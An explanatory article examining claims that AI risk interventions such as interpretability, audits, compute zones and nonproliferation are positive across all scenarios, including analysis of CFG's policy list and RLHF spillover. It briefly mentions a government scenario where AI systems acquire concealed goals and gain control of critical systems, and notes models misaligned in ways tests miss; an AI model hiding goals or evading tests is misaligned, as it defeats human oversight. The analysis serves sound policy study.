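# Claims that particular AI risk interventions are robustly positive across scenarios

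## What it means to call an intervention robustly positive

An intervention is any deliberate effort to lower the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), such as studying how models work inside, testing them for dangerous abilities, bringing engineers into government or guarding AI companies against theft. It is robustly positive if it does more good than harm under every plausible course of AI development, or nearly every one. The idea is attractive because experts disagree about how AI will develop, and a robustly positive intervention would be worthwhile whoever turns out to be right.

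*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, calls many actions "sensible in any possible future world". Its writers have very different forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, think AI will probably transform the world within about a decade. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual change of the kind that electricity and the internet brought. Both groups agree on the value of interpretability (research into what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs), independent audits, and technical expertise in government.

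Agreement across such a gap is some evidence in favor of these measures, but each writer may only expect them to do good in the future that writer finds likely. That is a weaker claim than saying they would do good in every future, and the essay does not support the stronger claim with a scenario-by-scenario search for harm.

### How the scenarios differ

A scenario is a possible course of AI development. Scenarios differ most often in timeline, takeoff and alignment difficulty, but who is competing with whom also matters.

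The timeline is how long it takes until AI systems can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people. It could be a few years, too short for new institutions or slow research to produce results, or decades, which would leave time to learn from weaker systems. The forecasters in Asterisk cover much of this range. In late 2025, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 more years. Beliefs about the timeline affect which safety work looks useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible and therefore favours safeguards that developers can quickly add to present training methods.

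Takeoff is how fast capabilities grow once AI does much of AI research. In a fast takeoff, each generation of systems helps to build the next one sooner, and years of progress may fit into months. In a slow takeoff, shortages of data or real-world experience limit progress even after AI has taken over most of the research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, concluded in August 2026 that companies were moving towards full automation of their research, but that the resulting speed-up was much less well understood. A fast takeoff would leave people little time to notice a problem and react, so Shah and colleagues allow for AI systems doing part of the safety work.

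Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue intended aims. If alignment is very easy, ordinary training and testing will be enough, and most of the remaining danger comes from how people choose to use AI. If it is very hard, a system may pass its tests while pursuing something else. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) describes five futures, one of which is near the hard end of this range. In that future, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, AI systems picked up concealed goals during training and now have significant control over critical systems.

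These variables interact, so an analyst has to test an intervention against combinations of them. For example, *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* maps strategies against both timeline and alignment difficulty, and suggests that a very short timeline might call for a global moratorium even where alignment is easy or moderately hard. The analyst also has to include the extremes of progress, because the OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) treats stalling, slowing, continuing and accelerating progress as all plausible up to 2030.

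An intervention's sign is positive if its total effect, including side effects, is good, and negative if that effect is bad. The sign can change between scenarios. For example, locking down a company's most powerful model helps if the main danger is theft by criminals, but the secrecy may make things worse if the main danger is abuse by the company itself. CFG's *AI Preparedness* warns policymakers that the same measure can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another.

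### Three versions of the claim

The most demanding version is that an intervention is positive in every scenario. "Sensible in any possible future world" reads most naturally this way, and CFG similarly recommends twenty policies that it expects to perform well in all five of its scenarios. A single plausible scenario where the intervention has a negative effect refutes such a claim. Confirming the claim is harder, since the list of scenarios might leave out such a scenario.

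A more modest version requires the intervention to be positive in most scenarios and do only slight harm in the rest. Fist, Khan and colleagues use a similar standard in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, asking that a measure cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely. Deciding what counts as little is difficult, and the same problem arises in the decision theory that much of this vocabulary comes from. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines the methods that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation for decisions where nobody can assign trustworthy probabilities. Lempert's group defines a robust strategy as one with small regret across many plausible futures, where regret is the shortfall from the best available option in each future. Mogensen and Thorstad found no rule for how small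 the regret must be, and presume that decision-makers must set the threshold themselves.

In the remaining version, an intervention is robustly positive if its average effect is positive under any reasonable weighting of the scenarios, even if it does serious harm in some of them. A weighting assigns each scenario a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. If an intervention has effects v₁, v₂ and v₃ in three scenarios with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the sum p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ must be above zero for every set of probabilities that a reasonable person could hold. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a related conclusion, that effects on the far future should dominate some of today's most important decisions. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reports their view that imprecise probabilities do not undermine the argument.

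A small example separates the three versions. The numbers are invented, and each score is the benefit compared with doing nothing.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention A | +3 | +1 | −1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Intervention B | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | 0.83 | 0.7 |

B is positive in every scenario, so its average is positive however the scenarios are weighted. A fails the every-scenario test because it has a loss of 1 in scenario 3, and it passes the small-losses test only if that loss counts as small.

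Whether A is positive under any reasonable weighting depends on how likely scenario 3 could reasonably be. If scenario 3 has weight w and the other two scenarios split the rest equally, A's average is 2 − 3w and B's is 1 − 0.5w. A's average is higher than B's when w is below 0.4, and it is negative when w is above two thirds. Two analysts could therefore accept every score in the table and still disagree about whether A is robust, if only one of them considers a weight of 0.7 reasonable. If every possible weighting counts as reasonable, including one that puts all the weight on a single scenario, the averaging test is the same as the every-scenario test.

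Regret gives another ranking. A's largest regret is 1.5, in scenario 3, where A scores −1 and B scores 0.5. B's largest regret is 2, in scenario 1. A planner minimizing the largest regret would therefore choose A, even though it is the only one of the two that ever does harm. "Low-regret" and "positive in every scenario" are different properties, although policy writing often treats them as much the same.

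A proven positive sign means only that an intervention is better than doing nothing, and the money or talent it requires could usually be put to other uses. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, an essay on acting when many possible consequences are unknown, points out that a robustly positive option need not be preferable to one whose sign is uncertain. With equal weights, A still ranks above B, even though B is positive in every scenario.

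### What the claim must fix

Nobody can test a claim of robustness until its author has chosen an outcome by which to judge the intervention. CFG judges policies by whether they strengthen Europe's strategic position, and on that basis recommends making it easier to build AI data centres in Europe. A reader who judges policies by their effect on the risk of a global catastrophe might worry that more computing power brings dangerous systems sooner, and could agree with CFG on the facts but judge the policy harmful.

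Some claims are meant to hold by more than one standard. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a compilation of podcast interviews, the host Rob Wiblin suggests that strong cybersecurity looks good to people concerned with national security and to those concerned with human extinction, and the policy expert Tantum Collins agrees. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, likewise argue that by building their capacity to regulate AI now and avoiding overregulation, governments can lower risk without meaningfully harming innovation.

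*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* separates outcome robustness from implementation robustness. An intervention has outcome robustness if moving the chosen outcome in the intended direction would be good in terms of what ultimately matters. It has implementation robustness if it would move the outcome that way without side effects large enough to cancel the gain. A safety programme could meet the first condition and fail the second, for instance by making AI companies complacent.

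The claim also needs a baseline of what would happen without the intervention. GO-Science left UK government policy interventions out of its scenarios so that officials could use them to test policies. If the scenarios had already included a well-staffed safety agency, adding one would have seemed to achieve nothing.

People who disagree about whether an intervention is positive or negative are sometimes comparing it with different alternatives. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested to Holden Karnofsky, a long-time funder of AI safety work, that better security might only give false comfort, since a state would still have the resources to steal a powerful model, and that perhaps companies should not train such models at all. Karnofsky replied that refusing to train is not much of a plan unless the whole world agrees to it for good. A half-protected model looks worse than no model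 but better than an unprotected one. Karnofsky was making the second comparison when he called security "quite robustly important", though he doubts elsewhere that people can judge much better than a coin toss whether their safety work helps or harms.

Finally, a claim that an intervention is robustly positive may concern one more project or a whole field, and it can be true of one but not the other. Interpretability as a field might have been well worth creating even if the next project in it repeats earlier work or draws a good researcher away from something more urgent. A project can also look beneficial on its own while the field does harm, since some harms appear only at the scale of the field. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* includes the charge that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Examining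 a single research grant would not reveal such an effect. Packages of policies raise the same difficulty. CFG describes each of its twenty options as robust but warns against picking only some of them, because missing parts can undermine the rest, so a government that adopts only three cannot assume that the claim still applies.

### Four interventions and how they could do harm

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* names eight broad concerns, some of them as speculative as the possibility that future AI systems will themselves have moral standing. Four more familiar kinds of harm matter most for the interventions examined here:

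- Capabilities spillover is the part of safety work that makes AI systems more capable, which may bring powerful AI sooner.
- False assurance is confidence in a system's safety that the evidence does not justify, and it can lead a company or a regulator to accept a danger they would otherwise have avoided.
- Power concentration is control of powerful AI by a small group that others cannot check.
- Political backlash is a public or partisan reaction that blocks useful safety measures or produces crude ones; the Institute for Progress fears broad bans on new data centres.

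Interpretability research risks spillover, because understanding a model can help engineers improve it, and false assurance, if people mistake a partial explanation for a complete one. Dangerous capability evaluations, which test models for abilities that could cause severe harm, can show developers which abilities to pursue, and a reassuring result may reflect a weak test. Technical expertise in government can concentrate power in an agency or in the companies that supply its staff, and using it heavy-handedly can provoke a backlash. Information security protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, but it can also help a few companies or states keep powerful AI to themselves, and weak defences can create false assurance.

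## How lists of robust AI policies are drawn up

Claims that an AI policy is robust often reach policymakers in lists, and compilers choose what to include in different ways. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, had its staff score policies against five scenarios. Writers in Asterisk looked instead for policies that people with opposing forecasts could all support. Either method can produce a list that includes a harmful policy.

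### Scoring policies against scenarios

CFG published its list at the start of April 2026. The think tank reports in Manifund's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers* that a $30,000 grant paid most of one analyst's salary for the first four months of that year.

The staff began with more than forty options. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) had proposed many of them, and three of its authors also wrote the CFG report. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work.) To stay on the list, an option had to help Europe in several futures, be concrete enough to act on, and fit with the rest.

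Seven staff members then assessed every option independently. They rated its urgency, political tractability and difficulty on scales from 1 to 3. To judge robustness, they noted in which of the five scenarios the option would be especially valuable and in which it might backfire. Each evaluator also stated how confidently they would recommend the option, and picked a top ten. CFG kept twenty options that performed well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many top-ten votes. An option received a warning flag if at least three of the seven saw significant downsides in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on which future came about. A flag called for closer attention but did not remove the option.

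One of the twenty policies is the special compute zone, an area with simpler rules for building AI data centres. Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and getting permits for a data centre there can take more than 48 months. In a zone, companies would deal with a single permitting office and build on approved sites, such as old coal plants that already have strong grid connections. CFG gives the zones 3 for urgency, 2 for tractability and 2 for difficulty, and also assesses their robustness.

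| Scenario | What happens | CFG's verdict on the zones | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows and AI spreads widely | Valuable | Efficient use of AI |
| Big AI | A few companies control the best systems | Essential | Alternatives to foreign cloud providers |
| Arms Race | The US and China compete and neglect safety | Critical | Europe needs its own computing power |
| Diplomacy | An incident, or evidence of catastrophic risk, brings governments together | Important | Secure sites for verifying agreements |
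| Takeoff | AI systems automate their own research | Critical | Europe needs its own computing power |

All five verdicts are positive. So are those for the other nineteen options, where the lowest are phrases such as "less relevant" and "less urgent". CFG flags none of the twenty options and names no scenario in which one would do harm, though it discusses drawbacks elsewhere in each entry. For the compute zones, the main drawback is that governments might invest too much, which could bring poor returns or a political backlash.

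The missing harms are easier to understand given how the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) judges policies. Its *The geopolitics of AGI* warns that Europe will be marginalised unless it prepares for AGI as a matter of security and prosperity. A reader who judges by the risk of catastrophe instead could put negative marks in the same table. In the Takeoff scenario, companies could use the extra computing power for automated research that people already struggle to oversee. In Diplomacy, governments might be negotiating a pause in AI development while new data centres made a pause more expensive to keep.

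If chips are scarce, the zones may mostly draw data centres to Europe that companies would otherwise have built elsewhere, which would hardly change the world's total. Europe's role in AI computing is also small. CFG notes that the large public AI facilities the EU is planning would hold about 500,000 advanced chips between them, while OpenAI alone expected to own more than a million by the end of 2025. The zones could therefore be negative when judged by catastrophic risk but do only slight harm.

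CFG's proposed "CERN for AI", modelled on the European particle physics laboratory, is harder to judge. Europe and partners such as the UK, Canada and Japan would set up a research institution with computing power on the scale of leading companies. Its staff would develop safety methods and explore routes to general-purpose AI that companies have neglected. CFG argues that the leading companies all follow similar strategies, so other routes are a hedge in case the common approach fails during a takeoff. That would lower the risk if one of the new routes proved safer. It might raise the risk if a new route led to more capable systems that were no safer, since companies elsewhere could then take it too. CFG considers only the first possibility, and calls the institution critical in the Arms Race and Diplomacy scenarios.

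The two yardsticks conflict most clearly over new public research agencies modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency. CFG calls these agencies critical in the Arms Race scenario because military applications and national champions would depend on state-backed research. Anyone whose main fear is the arms race would count that support for military applications and national champions as a drawback.

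Even by CFG's own standard, the scoring could miss harms, because a flag requires at least three worried evaluators out of seven. Suppose an option would do harm in one scenario, and each evaluator independently has a 30% chance of noticing. The chance that at least three notice is only about 35%. If each has a 50% chance, it rises to 77%. In practice, colleagues tend to share assumptions and overlook the same things, and adding more colleagues would not help much with that.

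CFG describes the scores as subjective and indicative, and they do seem loose. The report's executive summary and conclusion each list six "very urgent" options, but the conclusion replaces government expertise and research on hardening models against misuse with simpler digital regulation and stronger semiconductor policy. CFG's online Policy Explorer lets readers sort the options by urgency, difficulty and tractability, but not by robustness, the property in the report's title.

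The remaining weakness is that the evaluators scored the options one at a time, although CFG warns against splitting up the package. CFG says in its annex that the method does not capture how the value of one option depends on the others. For example, CFG wants Europe to be able to restrict access to its chipmaking technology if another country tries to coerce it, but says this threat is less credible while other countries can retaliate through energy supplies. The chip policy scores 2 for tractability, but the energy policy it relies on scores 1 and has the highest rating for difficulty.

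Europe is unlikely to adopt all twenty options. If each had an independent 90% chance of adoption, the chance of adopting all of them would be only about 12%. Policymakers therefore need to know which smaller combinations would still do good, and they can't work that out from separate scores for each option.

### Asking outsiders

An organisation can rely less on its own staff by consulting other experts. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, put possible safeguards to 24 American experts in a Delphi study, where participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others wrote. A wider range of people should catch more problems, but they still have to be asked the right question. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, found overwhelming support among 51 experts in 2023 for practices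 such as dangerous capability evaluations and third-party audits. As with the Asterisk essay, this support may not extend to futures that the experts think unlikely.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities used a design better suited to testing robustness. For its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, it approached 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 responses. Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce accident risk" but broader than a single project. They also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive. An analyst with both sets of answers can check whether people who expect transformative AI soon favour the same goals as those who expect it later. Rethink Priorities shares the results only on request, and it chose respondents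 for their knowledge of one school of thought, longtermist AI governance.

Roundtables provide weaker evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) offers six policy options after a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. The organisers had asked for "no-regrets" actions, meaning steps that improve preparedness without requiring confident predictions about AI. A step that needs no such predictions can still turn out badly in a future that nobody predicted. Federation staff drew up the options from the discussion and their own analysis, and they state that individual participants do not necessarily endorse them.

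### Agreement between opponents

The Asterisk essay came out of a workshop in July 2025, where members of both camps spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then wrote a first draft from conversations with the others, who say they rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

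This method favours general statements because they are easier for everyone to agree on than detailed ones. All five writers agree that governments should build technical expertise to track AI, but they do not settle how much power the experts should have or what should happen when a company disputes their findings. Side effects often depend on such details, so two people could endorse this recommendation and later oppose each other over the agency it led to.

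The writers sometimes support the same measure for different reasons. They all want more research on alignment, including interpretability. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it helpful, but expect much of the control over AI systems to come from other methods. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland consider it extremely important for "strong AGI", their term for AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans, because they expect the other controls to fail as systems become superhuman. Having two separate arguments makes the case for the measure more robust, since it may still be worthwhile if one of them fails. However, the writers would probably disagree if funding alignment research meant cutting funding for the other controls.

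People who disagree with each other can also share a mistaken expectation. All five writers expected that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI systems unable to discover new science independently. The part about science was proved wrong more than two years before then, when AI systems solved several long-open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science in the autumn of 2026.

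The case for most of the shared policies does not depend on that forecast. The writers recommend alignment research because current systems are often misaligned in ways tests fail to detect, and they recommend audits and government expertise because outsiders need to know what companies are building. Both reasons apply at least as strongly if AI can already do original research.

The essay also endorses the spread of AI through the economy as generally good, partly because people learn about AI's risks by using it. But that argument is strongest while AI works mainly as a tool, as the essay predicted it would for the next few years. Policies that take years to carry out, such as building a skilled government agency, may also do less good if events move faster than expected, though they remain positive.

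The agreement between people with opposite views is also weaker evidence for the shared policies because the forecast failed. The two camps differ mainly about the long run and had nearly the same expectations for the next few years, so their agreement was not an independent check where those expectations were wrong.

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, begin with aims instead of policies. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a form of coexistence in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and a global security order stable enough for them to build it. In a summary for Fudan University under the same title, Yuan (2026) highlights the claim that Washington and Beijing, though rivals, both want to remain able to decide their own futures. Judging policies by an aim that rivals share would avoid the problem with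 CFG's list, where the answer depends on whose position counts, but it would not show which policies serve that aim. People who agree on the need for stability can still disagree about whether, for example, restricting AI chip exports increases it.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025) that policymakers should prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They reject weighting scenarios by probability because they think nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. There are no similar past events to count, as there are for car accidents, and no exact model to calculate from, as there is for poker.

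They mainly recommend resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. They use "no regret" for measures that protect the foundations of democracy, such as a free press, and for measures that build knowledge and capacity, such as transparency rules and technical expertise in government. They also use it for practical defences, including early warning systems, incident reporting and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.

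Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that everything they recommend is robust. Open model releases, other ways of promoting competition, and dividing oversight among several regulators would help if AI remains a normal technology. They accept that these steps might make a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, harder to control, but they would still pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course may be impossible with open releases, since nobody can recall a model once others have copied its weights.

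Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls on chips, licences for developers or bans on publishing model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments could not enforce it for long. The knowledge needed to build advanced models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so the restrictions would have to become ever harsher.

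Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation would do damage while it lasted. Fewer companies would control the market, and only their researchers would have the deep access to advanced models that safety research needs. If many applications relied on one model, attackers could exploit a single flaw in all of them, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. A country that had relied on restrictions would be badly prepared when somebody leaked or stole a model. They concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence. In their view, it fails their test because it is positive in some scenarios and negative in others.

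The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It calls them perhaps 75% allies and shares many of their recommendations, including transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. It disputes the idea that a society can respond better to surprises when powerful AI is widely available. It asks whether a government that suddenly needed to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups would rather deal with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

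They also say that Narayanan and Kapoor attack a policy that hardly anyone supports. The AI Futures Project expects companies to reach dangerous capabilities long before open projects do, so it does not want to ban open models while leaving companies alone. It favours rules for companies and treaties between countries, which it argues would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misaligned AI. This is a good answer where the rules restrain the largest developers. It is less convincing for one of the reply's own examples, an agreement between the United States and China to keep chips away from rogue states, because that would leave the two strongest countries with fewer rivals.

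Another objection from the AI Futures writers affects the "no regret" list. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to have powerful AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. The AI Futures writers agree that this can work against human attackers, but point out that it fails if the defenders' own systems are misaligned. Encouraging defenders to adopt AI is therefore positive when alignment is easy and possibly negative when it is very hard, so it would need the same warning that Narayanan and Kapoor attach to open models.

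In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most, because openly available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium, a physical material that inspectors could control. However, they regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree, and they think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time to prepare.

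The value of a lead of a few months depends on how fast the takeoff is. If progress is gradual, defenders gain some time to fix their software and not much else. In a fast takeoff, the same lead could decide whether anyone has working safeguards in time. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a fast takeoff will happen. That forecast is reasonable, but their low estimate of what nonproliferation can achieve depends on it, and by their own test a policy judgement should hold up even if such an assumption is wrong.

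Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is hard to put into practice. The executive branch can restrict a handful of companies with one decision, but protecting hospitals, schools, power grids and small agencies requires legislation, money and cooperation among many organisations, at which the US government has a poor record. They add that the government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing.

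## When safety research speeds up capabilities enough to cancel its benefit

In the Asterisk essay, all five writers support alignment research. But if that research also advances capabilities and powerful AI arrives sooner, everyone else working on safety has less time to finish. The harm from that lost time could outweigh the benefit of the research.

### How spillover happens

Safety research can speed up capabilities most directly through its technical results. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls this effect a "capabilities externality" and cites training models on user preferences and making them more truthful as examples. Training on preferences can reward competence because users tend to prefer competent answers, and a more truthful model has to know more to be right more often. Interpretability findings and capability tests can also help developers build more capable models.

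Safety work can also speed up capabilities by three less direct routes. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* mentions talent, funding and awareness among them. A course that prepares people for safety research also teaches skills that AI companies pay for, and some graduates will build more powerful models. Warnings about how powerful AI could become may attract investors as well as regulators. Safer products also sell better. A business is more likely to buy a chatbot that doesn't insult its customers, and the revenue helps to pay for the next model, even if the safety technique didn't make the chatbot more capable.

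### A break-even rule

Suppose a project adds D units of safety work and brings powerful AI forward by d years. If the rest of the field would have done s units a year in that time, the acceleration prevents s × d units of work. The project leaves more safety work finished when powerful AI arrives only if D is greater than s × d.

A project of 10 researcher-years in a field that does 1,000 researcher-years of work a year breaks even if it brings powerful AI forward by 10/1,000 of a year, or 3.65 days. If the field does the equivalent of 100,000 researcher-years a year, as it might once AI systems do the research, the break-even point is about 53 minutes.

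These figures are illustrative, and d will usually be a guess. A 1% chance of bringing powerful AI forward by a year counts as much as a certain acceleration of 3.65 days. The rule covers only lost safety research, so other effects of faster progress need separate treatment. It also depends on several assumptions that can change the answer.

This calculation treats all safety work as equally valuable. If a project's work is five times as valuable as the work the field loses, the break-even point rises from 3.65 days to about 18 days. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers diminishing returns to alignment research, which would make the last days before powerful AI worth less than earlier ones. Those last days could also be worth more, because researchers may learn most from systems that are nearly dangerous.

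The answer also depends on which period is lost. Suppose a discovery today brings every later step in AI development forward by one day. Researchers lose a day with today's models but have as long as before with each later generation. If AI systems eventually do most safety research, they will still have the same amount of time for it, so the discovery costs one day of work at roughly today's rate. (The cost is higher if the field grows with the calendar, as funders and universities gradually expand it, because it then loses a day at its final size.)

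The 53-minute figure applies when a project done by people today shortens the later period in which AI does the research, for instance by making takeoff faster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that hurried development causes such a loss by leaving less time for safety research at a given level of capability. A project done in that later period would have AI help too. If its 10 researchers also became 100 times as productive, the break-even point would return to 3.65 days. The field might not reach the equivalent of 100,000 researchers, however. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure.

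d should include only acceleration that would not have happened anyway. If a safety team publishes a training method three months before a company would have found it, powerful AI probably arrives much less than three months sooner, because progress depends on many other things. D needs the same correction, because the company's version would also have brought some of the safety benefit.

### The reply that safety researchers are too few

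Paul Christiano argues in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that spillover from safety work should normally be a small part of AI progress. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI, they aren't trying to speed up progress, and each additional person makes less difference in a crowded field.

If capabilities researchers do C units of work a year and a safety project incidentally adds c units, the project brings powerful AI forward by about c/C years. By the break-even rule, the project then helps if D/s is greater than c/C, that is, if it contributes a larger share of a year's safety work than of a year's capabilities work.

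Suppose 50,000 researchers work full time on capabilities and 1,000 on safety. A safety project that takes 10 researcher-years is 1% of a year's safety work. To cancel its benefit, the project would also have to contribute 1% of a year's capabilities work, or 500 researcher-years. Each researcher on the project would have to advance capabilities, by accident, as much as 50 full-time capabilities researchers do.

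Training programmes also do well on these numbers. If seven of ten graduates go into safety and three into capabilities, they add 0.7% to yearly safety work and 0.006% to yearly capabilities work.

This reply works well for an ordinary project, but it relies on averages. Some safety researchers work at the companies with the best models, and a single idea or a new company can matter more than hundreds of ordinary researchers. The reply also becomes weaker as the safety field grows. If there were only five capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, each safety researcher would need to accidentally speed up capabilities as much as five capabilities researchers do, instead of 50.

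### Human-feedback training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of a safety technique that may have sped up AI. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the original model to produce answers the reward model rates highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge.

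Christiano still thinks the work was worthwhile. Researchers needed a basic method before they could study how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also build on it. In his view, companies would have adopted RLHF or something similar once it became commercially important. He adds that holding it back would have hidden how capable models already were and led to a more abrupt jump later, which would have undone most of the delay.

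He also estimated the harm, with a "wild" guess that his involvement in RLHF and early language model training sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, critics pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about two months before the post. One argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had an effect comparable to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved too, and that much of the excitement came from a free, convenient chat interface. He thought ordinary training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

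The critic guessed that total investment in AI was $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and estimated the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

The difference is large enough to change the sign of the net effect. Suppose ten people spent three years on RLHF, adding 30 researcher-years, and the safety field does 1,000 a year. An acceleration of four days would lose about 11 researcher-years, so the project would pass. An acceleration of four to eight weeks, which is half the critic's estimate, would lose about 77 to 153. The project would then fail unless each of its researcher-years was worth roughly three to five of those lost. It would pass more easily if the safety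 field were smaller.

Later evidence did not settle the matter. The critic noted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot (Sydney) behaved much worse than ChatGPT and had reportedly been trained without RLHF. If so, RLHF may have been what made a chatbot good enough to sell. But other commenters suspected that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly.

Another commenter argued that the work was neutral if others would have done it anyway, and negative if they wouldn't have. Someone replied that doing the work sooner and differently still matters, and that any harm has to be weighed quantitatively against the benefit. That is right, and it applies to the critics too, because showing that RLHF helped ChatGPT does not by itself show that the research was harmful on balance.

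### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Concern about AI risk may have sped up AI capabilities more by leading people to found companies than by producing any technique. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Legg said the following year that AI was his number one risk for the century. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had publicly warned about superhuman AI before they helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit meant to benefit humanity. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021 to give safety a larger role.

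Some people in the field regret its support for such companies. *Big Picture AI Safety* summarizes interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When they were asked what mistakes the field had made, one of the most common answers was that it had supported the leading companies, which led to a race. There was no consensus, and the interviewer warns that the sample was not representative.

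The founders' motives are easier to establish than their companies' effect on timelines. Without these companies, Google and others would still have worked on AI, perhaps with less money and less competition. The main technical advances did not come from safety research. As a commenter on Christiano's post points out, mainstream language researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training it to predict text had no connection to alignment. But OpenAI might not have existed without concern about AI risk. Christiano thinks the involvement of safety-minded people in training language models is a better argument for a negative impact than RLHF is.

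The companies also employ safety researchers. If one company brought powerful AI forward by six months, a field doing 1,000 researcher-years of safety work a year would lose 500 researcher-years. A company with 100 safety researchers would make up for that in five years if they would not otherwise have worked on safety and their work was as good as the work lost. Nobody knows whether the real acceleration was close to nothing, six months or several years, so this history shows that spillover can be very large, but not that it outweighed the benefit.

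### Attempts to measure spillover

Most attempts to separate safety from capabilities rest on the principle of differential technological development, a term Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes influencing the order in which technologies arrive by advancing those that reduce a risk and delaying those that increase it. The researchers compare this with promoting low-emission technologies to limit climate change, and think it may be especially promising for AI and synthetic biology.

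The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, which could have spared the Americas massive epidemics. Sandberg prefers speeding up protective technologies to relying on bans, which tend to fail when a technology is cheap to develop in secret, when many people want it, and when no single authority can decide.

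Sandbrink and colleagues note that the approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. In AI safety, foresight is difficult because one technique can advance both safety and capabilities. The comparison of shares above is a simple version of the principle that a project should advance safety by a larger fraction than it advances capabilities.

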